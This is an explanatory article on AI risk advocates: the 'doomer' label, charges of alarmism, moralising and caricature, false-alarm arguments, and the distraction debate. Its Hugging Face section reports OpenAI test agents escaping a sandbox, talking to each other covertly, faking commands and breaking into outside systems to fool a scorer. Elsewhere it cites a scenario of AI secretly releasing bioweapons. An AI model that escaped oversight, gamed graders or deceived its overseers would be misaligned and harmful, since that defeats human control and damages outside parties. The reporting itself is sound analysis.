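# Accusations of alarmism, moralising and caricature against AI risk advocates

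## Who are the people called "AI doomers", and what are they accused of?

AI risk advocates are people who argue in public that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that governments, companies and researchers should do more to prevent it. Most of them have in mind human extinction or some equally permanent loss of humanity's future, which the field calls existential risk. Opponents tend to call them "doomers". The advocates include a Nobel laureate, senior staff at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, policy campaigners, bloggers and a small number of street protesters. They disagree about how likely the catastrophe is and, more bitterly, about what to do.

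The danger they describe comes from superintelligence, meaning AI that is better than people at most or all mental work. Developers train such a system rather than writing its goals line by line, and advocates doubt that anyone yet knows how to make a trained system reliably pursue what people want, a problem known as alignment. A misaligned superintelligence would not need to hate people to kill them. The journalist Jesse Singal notes in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that advocates often illustrate this with the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary machine whose only aim is to make paperclips and which kills people because they are in the way.

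Many advocates also expect the change to come fast. An AI that can do AI research could build a better AI, which could then build an even better one, and the people nominally in charge might have little time to spot a mistake. Wennerberg's *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in November 2026 that an AI as capable as an employee of an AI lab would arrive in 2027. In the worst scenario on the group's website, the AI secretly plants biological weapons in major cities, sets them off at the same time and sends drones after the survivors.

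People who worry about AI risk often express their worry as one number, p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or something comparable. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable" on British television in September 2026, according to Prospect's sceptical essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris gave "maybe 20%" for a single year, but for a much wider outcome, in which misaligned AI stops people from living normally because they are dead, enslaved or caught in collateral damage such as a major war. The most pessimistic researchers think extinction is probable if anyone builds superintelligence.

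These figures are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and different disasters, and some assume that superintelligence arrives. Campaigners are also not the only people who worry. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2026), cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Alexander is an advocate himself, and the survey question combined two outcomes that respondents might rate quite differently, but the answers make it hard to treat a 10% estimate as a fringe position.

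### Companies, institutes and street protests

Some advocates work for the firms they worry about. Hubinger does, and so did Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 set off a public row. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warns of the danger while selling the product. In autumn 2026 he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing AI development but included a caveat about China, as the podcaster Liron Shapira noted in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. Outsiders find this combination odd. Wennerberg accepts that the researchers are sincere, but thinks most people who believed such numbers would be frantic and would be unlikely to respond by becoming a safety lead at a major lab. Insiders usually answer that the race would go on without them, with less careful people running it.

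Other advocates work in research and policy groups. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 30,000 people signed. Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Signing did not commit anyone to a probability of extinction or a policy, which helps explain why rivals and critics of one another all signed.

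Groups in this part of the movement use quite different methods. The AI Futures Project favours slowing development so that researchers can get alignment right before anyone builds superintelligence, around 2040, and regards a permanent halt as unrealistic. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, pays popular YouTube creators to promote its message. When The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on the group in April, its own channel had drawn just over 8,000 views across 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration had drawn 1.6 million.

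The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) takes a harder line. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue that nobody should build superintelligent AI, because building it with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their 2025 book making this argument, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, became a bestseller. Journalists generally use Yudkowsky as their example of a doomer.

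Protesters are also called doomers. PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful systems. Stop AI uses civil disobedience. Its members have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters, and some lived in homeless shelters so they could work for the cause full time. Few people take part in the protests. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people attended one outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026.

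Like the so-called doomers, researchers in "AI ethics" criticise the AI companies, but they care most about present harms such as biased decisions and fraud, and many regard talk of extinction as a distraction. The pause letter made this disagreement public. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes it as an emerging conflict of identity between people who worry about AI's existing social effects and people who worry about powerful future systems. Accelerationists, by contrast, want AI to advance faster and see regulation as the main threat.

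### From the pause letter to autumn 2026

- March 2023: the Future of Life Institute publishes the pause letter.
- May 2023: the Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- September 2025: Yudkowsky and Soares publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- 10 April 2026: an attacker throws a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.
- July 2026: OpenAI agents escape a training environment and hack Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models, as Singal recounts.
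- 8 September 2026: Coxon announces his resignation on X, saying that AI companies are not acting responsibly, as Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press.
- Autumn 2026: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*.
- 23 November 2026: the psychologist Steven Pinker continues a public exchange with Alexander in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

### The word "doomer"

In arguments about climate change, a doomer is someone who thinks collapse is coming and that trying to stop it is pointless. Hardly anyone holds that view about AI. Opponents of AI risk advocates apply the word both to people who think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices and to people who think it is close to certain. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and wants better safety testing gets the same name as someone who puts it at 95% and wants a worldwide ban.

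Some critics stretch the label "AI doomer" further. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don’t Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a hostile commentary from September 2026, applies it to both San Francisco Bay Area activists and Amodei's Anthropic, and claims that both believe they should be in charge of AI. This accusation is about power and has little to do with a person's p(doom).

Most people called AI doomers dislike the term. TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* reports that Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studied the AI safety scene in the Bay Area, said he had never heard anyone in it call themselves a doomer. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told the same outlet that the word mainly marks the speaker as an accelerationist and the person being described as the enemy. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a 2026 podcast interview about the culture of AI researchers,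 describes it as Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. Advocates also have a more principled complaint, which is that a tribal name makes people feel disloyal when they revise their AI forecasts in response to new evidence.

There are exceptions. Shapira, a member of PauseAI, hosts a show called *Doom Debates* and used "AI Doomers" in the headline of *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*. Advocates' allies also have a loaded label of their own. *The Nation*, a large left-wing American magazine, published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). "Denier" has much the same fault as "doomer", since it can cover both a person who has studied the arguments and thinks the risk is 1% and a person who has never considered them.

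Critics who still say "doomer" can reasonably reply that they need some word and nobody has offered them a better one. Most advocates used to say that they worked on "AI safety". People with smaller worries then took up the name, and the advocates abandoned it rather than fight over it in public, according to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*. Yudkowsky promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism" instead, but few people adopted it. Critics are therefore told that "AI safety" is now inaccurate and that "doomer" is rude. A movement with a large political programme can't expect its opponents to do without a name for it. Still, this justifies having a short word more than it justifies choosing one that many people use as an insult.

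The alternatives to "doomer" all have problems. The most common suggestion is "AI pessimist", with "AI concerned" for people who are less gloomy. But "pessimist" also fits the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who are deeply pessimistic about AI and scathing about extinction scenarios, and it fits poorly the many advocates who are optimistic about other technologies. An advocate who thinks a treaty against superintelligence is achievable could fairly claim to be an optimist. Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed sorting people by their estimate of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. His terms were "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2%, "AGI-wary" from about 2% to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" from 20% to 80% and "AGI-grim" above that. He suggested separate terms for what people want done, which is sensible,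 because people with the same forecast can want different policies. None of these terms has caught on. "AI risk advocate" describes what somebody does in public and leaves open how worried they are, but this is a smaller limitation than the others have.

Another approach is to label narratives rather than people. Morris (2026), in *VET*, sorts public talk about AI into narratives of Hype, Doom, Denial and Normalcy, so a speaker can draw on more than one.

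### Three accusations

Alarmism is the charge that advocates warn of the danger more strongly than the evidence justifies. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who became the Trump administration's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong". Krishnan's remark concerns timing, and a late arrival of AGI would count against the short forecasts more than against the warning that it is dangerous. The Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* makes the broader complaint that the predicted catastrophes never arrive on schedule and the demands for government control never shrink.

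Moralising means treating a disagreement as a fault of character, or blaming people when the question calls for an argument about consequences. The Dossier's September commentary attributes this attitude to the activists: "People whose values do not align are unacceptable risks to the future of humanity." That is a critic's description, and a dispute among advocates in autumn 2026 provides better evidence. Alexander objected to colleagues who hold that "the only ethical course" is to stop building advanced AI at once, whatever competitors do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, under the heading "Building a Thing That Might Kill Everyone is Deontologically Evil", meaning wrong in itself and not merely because of its results. The heading condemns an act and not a person, though engineers who do this work may feel personally condemned.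 Alexander has used strong moral language too. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, he called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

Caricature is the charge that advocates misdescribe the people who disagree with them. Its classic form is the straw man, in which a writer attacks a weaker version of an opponent's view instead of the real one. In the same autumn dispute, for example, Alexander coined the name SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and defined it as a position with no plan for what happens if everyone else keeps racing. The AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objected that this was "a strawman version of unilateral pauses". In the version Irving defends, one company stops its research on making AI more capable, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts training again if its rivals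 don't follow. Arguments against a pause with no fallback may not apply to this version.

One check for caricature is the ideological Turing test, which the economist Bryan Caplan named in 2011. Someone passes it by stating an opponent's view so well that people who hold the view would accept the statement as their own. Mowshowitz tried it on Alexander. His summary has Alexander believing that a worldwide pause would be best but probably won't happen, that much of humanity's chance therefore depends on AI companies that take alignment seriously, and that telling those companies to stop alone would wreck that chance. The summary "Alexander opposes a pause" would have failed, because Alexander supports a global one. The opponent has to judge whether a summary passes. Shapira's show notes for a debate with the short seller Steven Balik include a segment titled "Liron Passes the Ideological Turing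 Test", but Balik's opinion on that counts for more than the title.

People often make the three accusations together, but any of them can be true while the others are false. Mowshowitz condemns the building of dangerous AI in the strongest moral terms, but carefully sets out Alexander's reasoning in the same post. Irving's complaint about a straw man could be right even if Alexander neither exaggerated the danger nor insulted anybody. If the true risk is tiny, an advocate who describes the sceptics' case scrupulously and then politely puts the chance of extinction at 90% is alarmist, but is not moralising or caricaturing anyone. An activist who calls every AI engineer a murderer is moralising even if the true risk is high, in which case the engineers still have reason to take the warning seriously.

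A fourth complaint, often made alongside these, is about motive. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) recounts that after Coxon's resignation, accounts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a bought-and-paid-for campaign. Johnston, who defends the advocates and sees industry money behind the backlash, concedes that many well-funded groups are promoting the warnings. But a warning can be accurate or exaggerated whether or not the person giving it is paid.

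Tone is a poor guide to alarmism as well. Wennerberg was unsettled that Hubinger announced a one-in-ten chance of extinction about as casually as a fun fact, whereas Stop AI's posters read "AI WILL KILL US ALL". If the real probability is one in a thousand, Hubinger overstated the danger a hundredfold despite the mild tone.

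## Have the warnings been false alarms?

Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so critics often judge AI risk advocates by their record and accuse them of crying wolf. Some critics mean that people have feared every important new technology and been wrong each time. At a New York Times event in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo said that people had once thought everything from trains to electricity meant the end of the world. Others mean that advocates called particular AI systems dangerous, or named dates for disaster, and then nothing happened. Kevin Roose, the journalist who moderated Guo's panel, thought people were starting to discount the predictions because companies kept releasing systems and the world didn't end.

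If a group has repeatedly been wrong in the same direction, even a listener who knows nothing about AI has good reason to give its next warning less weight. But that record has to consist of what the group predicted, and critics who call the warnings false alarms seldom quote a prediction. Sceptics have a record too, including some failed forecasts about what AI would never be able to do.

### Past predictions of technological doom

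Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that for as long as anyone now alive can remember, people have expected industrial technology to destroy civilisation, through nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation, global warming and now AI. Civilisation is still here, and the essay infers that something about modern society produces these beliefs whether or not they are true. It grants, however, that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately.

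This is a reasonable way to set a starting estimate. Someone who has watched five widely believed apocalypses fail to arrive should want unusually good evidence for the sixth. However, the same essay undercuts Guo's version of the argument. Its author looked for popular predictions of technological apocalypse during the Industrial Revolution, and in response to trains, mass production and electric light, and found none. The nearest thing was the "coal question", a worry among intellectuals that coal would run out and industrial civilisation would collapse, which the public mostly ignored. According to the essay, popular fear of a technological apocalypse began after the First World War, when people reasoned that weapons would keep getting more destructive.

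Victorian doctors wrongly speculated that the speed and jolting of trains could drive passengers insane, but that mistake is a poor precedent for a claim about human extinction. The relevant precedents are earlier warnings of extinction, and there have been perhaps half a dozen of those in about a century.

Some of those entries are also not clear failures. The biologist Paul Ehrlich was wrong when he wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. But most people who warned about nuclear war said that it could happen, and the weapons that worried them still exist. The "Y2K bug", a fault in how old software stored dates, is harder to classify. Programmers spent years fixing it before January 2000, which may be why so little went wrong, although countries that did much less work also had few serious failures.

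Expert opinion also differs between the cases. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists had examined the idea and could explain that it was wrong because cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. AI researchers have not been able to give a similar reason to dismiss the warnings about AI, and many of them share the worry.

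A sceptic can reply that knowing how to build a technology is different from knowing what it will do to the world. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, published in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026, is by two critics of environmental apocalypticism who disclaim any expertise in AI. They say that, in their experience, new risks usually turn out to be much like old ones, and that people should examine the actual path to a catastrophe before trusting a precise-looking probability. That advice is sound, but following it requires examining AI in particular, not just listing other people's mistakes.

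### GPT-2, the pause letter and other supposed false alarms

GPT-2 is probably the most famous supposed false alarm. In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs of English. It published a small version and held back the largest, citing the risk that people would use it for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. OpenAI gave no probabilities for these misuses and did not mention extinction. Headline writers turned the announcement into a story about an AI too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse.

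The worry about GPT-2 was wrong as a forecast. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, agrees that the model was harmless and that the episode sounds funny now. He still thinks the concern was reasonable, because OpenAI did not know what would happen once anyone could produce text on demand. A nine-month delay was a precaution with little downside. But "we don't know what this will do" would justify holding back almost any new model, and people will stop believing a company that says it often.

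Anthropic had a more concrete reason for withholding Claude Mythos in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that the model could have given attackers unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. He is mostly taking Anthropic's word for it, though he points to the bugs it has publicly identified and to the large technology firms that agreed to co-operate. Anthropic first gave the model to selected partners so they could fix their software. In a reply reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that the company had models of this class in February and released them generally in June, after building stronger safeguards. According to Singal's *Will AI Kill You?*, OpenAI decided in September not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. Outsiders could inspect the flaws in the Mythos case, which is a reason not to dismiss that decision as a repeat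 of GPT-2.

The 2023 pause letter contains no forecast that could have failed. The signatories objected that labs were racing to build systems that nobody could understand or reliably control, and they wanted shared safety rules before the next generation. They did not predict that the next model would cause a catastrophe, or give a date for one. No major lab paused, much stronger models came out, and there was no catastrophe. This refutes anyone who took the letter to mean that GPT-5 would kill people, but not the view that the risk was too uncertain to accept. The warning was so loose that a quiet few years could hardly have shown it to be wrong, which is a fair complaint about the letter but does not make it a false alarm.

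Some of the rules that advocates proposed give critics better evidence of false alarms. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy nonprofit, put models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 computing operations in a class that could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. It wanted their developers to accept outside audits, and to halt or withdraw models that they couldn't prove trustworthy. Meta had already released Llama 2 for anyone to download, and its largest version was above the lower limit. Advocates can propose a rule for a type of model without predicting that the model will cause a disaster. But when the rule covers systems already in harmless use, people understandably remember it as a failed prediction.

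Yudkowsky made the clearest dated prediction that failed, but it was about nanotechnology rather than AI. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, pointed out in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that in about 1999, when Yudkowsky was around 20, he expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would lead to extinction by default. Yudkowsky has since disowned his writing from that period. It's fair to hold this against his judgement to some extent, but much less fair to hold it against Hinton's. Yudkowsky now generally declines to say when he expects superintelligence, which keeps him from missing another date but also makes his position harder to test.

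### AI 2027 and its moving dates

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is much easier to check because it describes the development of AI almost month by month. In the scenario, AI automates programming and then AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings it kills nearly everyone in 2030. None of the dates for catastrophe has passed, so it is too early to call the predicted disaster a false alarm, but the parts set in 2025 and 2026 can be compared with events.

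Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, introduced the scenario by saying that the team was "highly uncertain" and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a similar piece Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, about the years to 2026, later read like a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history. Alexander helped to write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

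The title of *AI 2027* led many readers to take 2027 as the team's central forecast. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, had a median of 2030 for a "superhuman coder", meaning he thought it equally likely to arrive before or after that year. FutureSearch's *Parts of a 2025 forecast of dangerous AI have started to come true* reports that FutureSearch's own forecasters had expected slower progress, and that the *AI 2027* team drifted towards their view during 2025. In early 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland moved back towards earlier dates. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would give up all its human programmers to keep, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

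Newspapers reported the first of these changes as if the apocalypse had been postponed. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction". In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that this article and others contained substantial errors. The project had changed its estimate of when AI would reach certain abilities, and had never announced a date for the end of humanity. Forecasters ought to move their estimates in both directions as evidence comes in.

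The project graded its forecasts again in mid-2026. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The update judged the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate, and its forecast of how far Chinese models would trail American ones to be about right. The scenario was wrong to expect the Chinese government to merge the country's AI projects by then, and wrong about how secure the leading American company would be. Its largest error was expecting AI to become a much more prominent public issue. The survey the project had chosen to measure this showed no increase.

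The forecasters graded their own predictions and left some older ones out of the latest comparison. They also made their forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. This makes sense for forecasting technology rather than politics, but if governments slow development and 2030 passes without the predicted advances, the forecasters will be able to say that the forecast was never tested.

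By November the comparison had changed again. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz discusses an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. He puts this progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. So the scenario has held up well as a forecast of capabilities, and it is premature to call it a false alarm in 2026. Its success in forecasting coding ability is much weaker evidence about whether the resulting AIs would kill anyone.

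### How much should a few quiet years count?

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a forecaster gives AI a 5% chance of causing a disaster each year and a sceptic gives it 0.1%. Five years then pass without a disaster. The forecaster's estimate implied a 77% chance of this (0.95^5), and the sceptic's implied a 99.5% chance (0.999^5). An onlooker who initially thought the two were equally likely to be right should now give the forecaster's view a probability of 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.995), or 44%, down from 50%.

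If a different forecaster had put the chance of disaster within those five years at 90%, the probability of a quiet outcome on that view would have been only 0.10. The onlooker's confidence in the view would then fall from 50% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.995), or about 9%. It would take about 46 quiet years for the onlooker's confidence in the forecaster who said 5% a year to fall that far.

Most well-known estimates are closer to the milder forecast. If Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade means 10%, ten quiet years would lower the onlooker's confidence only to about 48%. People who treat each uneventful model release as a refutation are therefore claiming far more than the evidence supports, unless they are arguing with someone who predicted near-certain disaster by now.

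The example assumes that the danger is the same every year, which few advocates believe. They expect the risk to be small until AI systems can outmanoeuvre the people in charge of them, and then to rise steeply. If so, we can learn even less from quiet years with weaker systems. Sceptics can justifiably find this too convenient, since it lets advocates explain away any number of quiet years. Advocates can best answer this by saying in advance how weaker systems would behave if their theory is right.

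Warnings of extinction are also hard to judge from history, because no one would survive to record a correct one. Every such warning on record will have failed, however dangerous the world has been. Survival still has some value as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad and lives because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. The problem also does not excuse Ehrlich, because many people would have survived the famines he predicted and could have confirmed that he was right.

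### The Hugging Face break-in

Advocates had warned that AI trained to succeed at tasks would pursue success in ways its makers had not intended. In July 2026 this happened on a large scale. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, and had reduced their usual safeguards for the test. It meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to leave messages for each other, got onto the internet, and broke into computers belonging to Hugging Face and OpenAI. No human told them to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a "warning shot" for the company and the world.

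Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attack.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, explains in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that most of the AI agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer of their test. The early explanation was that they wanted to steal the answers, but they had already worked out how to get those. They believed that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI says that it made no such check, so the agents gained nothing.

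Cotra had expected a handful of agents, but the investigation found about 1,200 communicating with one another, 700 of which worked together on the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. Most of the effort went into tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

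Alexander wrote *The Hugging Face Incident* before these findings came out. It starts with the mitigating factors: the test was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some guardrails, and it may have built the test environment badly. He still regards the break-in as a textbook case of what advocates had described. Their opponents had argued that language models don't have goals and simply imitate people. *AI 2027* answered that this would change once companies trained models to complete long tasks, because the training would reward whatever led to success.

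The critics in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and describe the deception as learned tactics, but they say this is no reason to be unconcerned. They disagree with the advocates less than it seems, because the advocates' argument, like the paperclip example, has never depended on an AI having a will of its own.

The break-in is strong evidence against the claim that language models would not behave like this, but much weaker evidence for warnings of extinction. The agents took some private data and passwords, nobody was hurt, and they made little effort to hide from human investigators. Cotra draws a stronger conclusion. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She also thinks that within six months the best AI agents will probably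 be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. Her percentage is only an impression, but her forecast can be tested at the end of February 2027, and critics who complain that advocates never make testable claims should check it then.

### Low risk, for now

A sceptic could point out that METR's own staff do not think today's models are about to cause a catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave, and they did not think the company's evidence was good enough to rule out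 misalignment with confidence. Their review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal report.

The verdict counts against anyone who said the models of mid-2026 were on the verge of killing people. It offers little reassurance about their successors, because it rests on a limit in capability that AI companies are working to remove. Anthropic raised its rating of the same risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

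### Do people ignore warnings after a false alarm?

Even a reasonable warning could do harm if it made people ignore a later one. The best evidence on this comes from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which turn out to be false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes in areas with different false-alarm rates. Where that rate was one standard deviation higher, they estimated 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries, other things being equal. The obvious explanation is that people had stopped taking shelter, though Simmons and Sutter did not observe what people did.

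For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The actual rate of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether that person reported taking protective action. Residents also didn't know the rate, and generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. People's accounts of their own behaviour are less reliable than death records, so this study doesn't refute the earlier one, but together they suggest that false alarms do not reliably make people less likely to act on warnings.

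These results carry over to AI only loosely. A tornado warning comes from one official source, calls for a simple action, and proves right or wrong within about an hour. Warnings about AI come from many people who disagree with each other, may call for an international treaty, and are never followed by an all-clear. If people who get tornado warnings don't keep an accurate count of the false ones, the public is unlikely to keep one for AI. Advocates' reputation for crying wolf may therefore depend less on their forecasts than on how headline writers and opponents retell them, as happened with GPT-2.

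In a laboratory study, *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had participants use forecasts and advice to decide whether to treat icy roads. People followed the advice less when it produced many false alarms. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference, but telling people the probability of freezing improved both their compliance and their decisions. An advocate who says "10% within a decade" helps listeners in the same way, because they can see that a quiet year was the most likely outcome.

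## Do extinction warnings distract from present harms or serve AI companies?

Critics of AI risk advocates often combine two accusations, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms and that it is a sales pitch for AI companies. Either could be true without the other. A warning could draw attention away from biased decisions, fraud and job loss even if it came from a campaigner who has never taken money from an AI company. And a company could profit from frightening people even if the public still cared just as much about present harms.

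### The distraction charge

In 2023, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna made one of the best-known cases for focusing on present harms in Scientific American's *Focus on AI’s real harms, not end-of-humanity hype*. They list harms AI already causes, including routine discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care, the spread of hate speech and misinformation in languages other than English, and management software that helps employers underpay their staff. They call these the real threat, rather than AI's "imagined potential to wipe out humanity". They also distrust the research behind the excitement about AI because, they argue, too much of it comes from corporate labs or academics with heavy industry funding.

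An editorial in *Nature* that June made a similar argument, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". *Big bang, low bar*, an academic reply, quotes the passage. The science writer Philip Ball repeated the charge in *Prospect* in 2026, with support from Jack Stilgoe of University College London. Stilgoe thinks that regulators who plan for "a future fantasy" will give up on governing existing technology.

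In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument from what critics have said in the press. These critics claim that talk of extinction brings hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, and turns companies' and politicians' attention towards systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues find most of this unsupported. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the rush of investment, and executives dominate policy debates in plenty of industries where nobody talks about extinction. The paper is not neutral, however, because Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

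Their main objection is that the amount of attention people pay to AI isn't fixed. A headline about extinction might draw readers away from football rather than from algorithmic bias, and might even make them curious about bias. They concede that the two concerns sometimes compete for developers' effort. A developer worried about present harms might focus on removing prejudice from its training data, which might do nothing about a system that escapes human control.

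### What happens to people who read extinction headlines

The most direct test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), in which two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance so that they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

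Participants in three groups read five headlines, each with its opening lines. One group read only about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another only about its immediate dangers to society, and another only about its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

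They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, all through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The samples were balanced for gender and ideology. The three studies measured 19 outcomes, including whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI. The published article focuses on three ratings: whether AI can cause a harm, how likely the harm is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

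The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines in points on each scale. The adjusted P value accounts for the large number of hypotheses, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only if this value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
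| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

As one would expect, the headlines raised fears of catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they also distracted people, ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. Six of those seven estimates rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. The seventh, in Study 2, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed significance. Study 3 was larger and found no such fall. Its figures imply a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a large drop is unlikely but a small one is possible.

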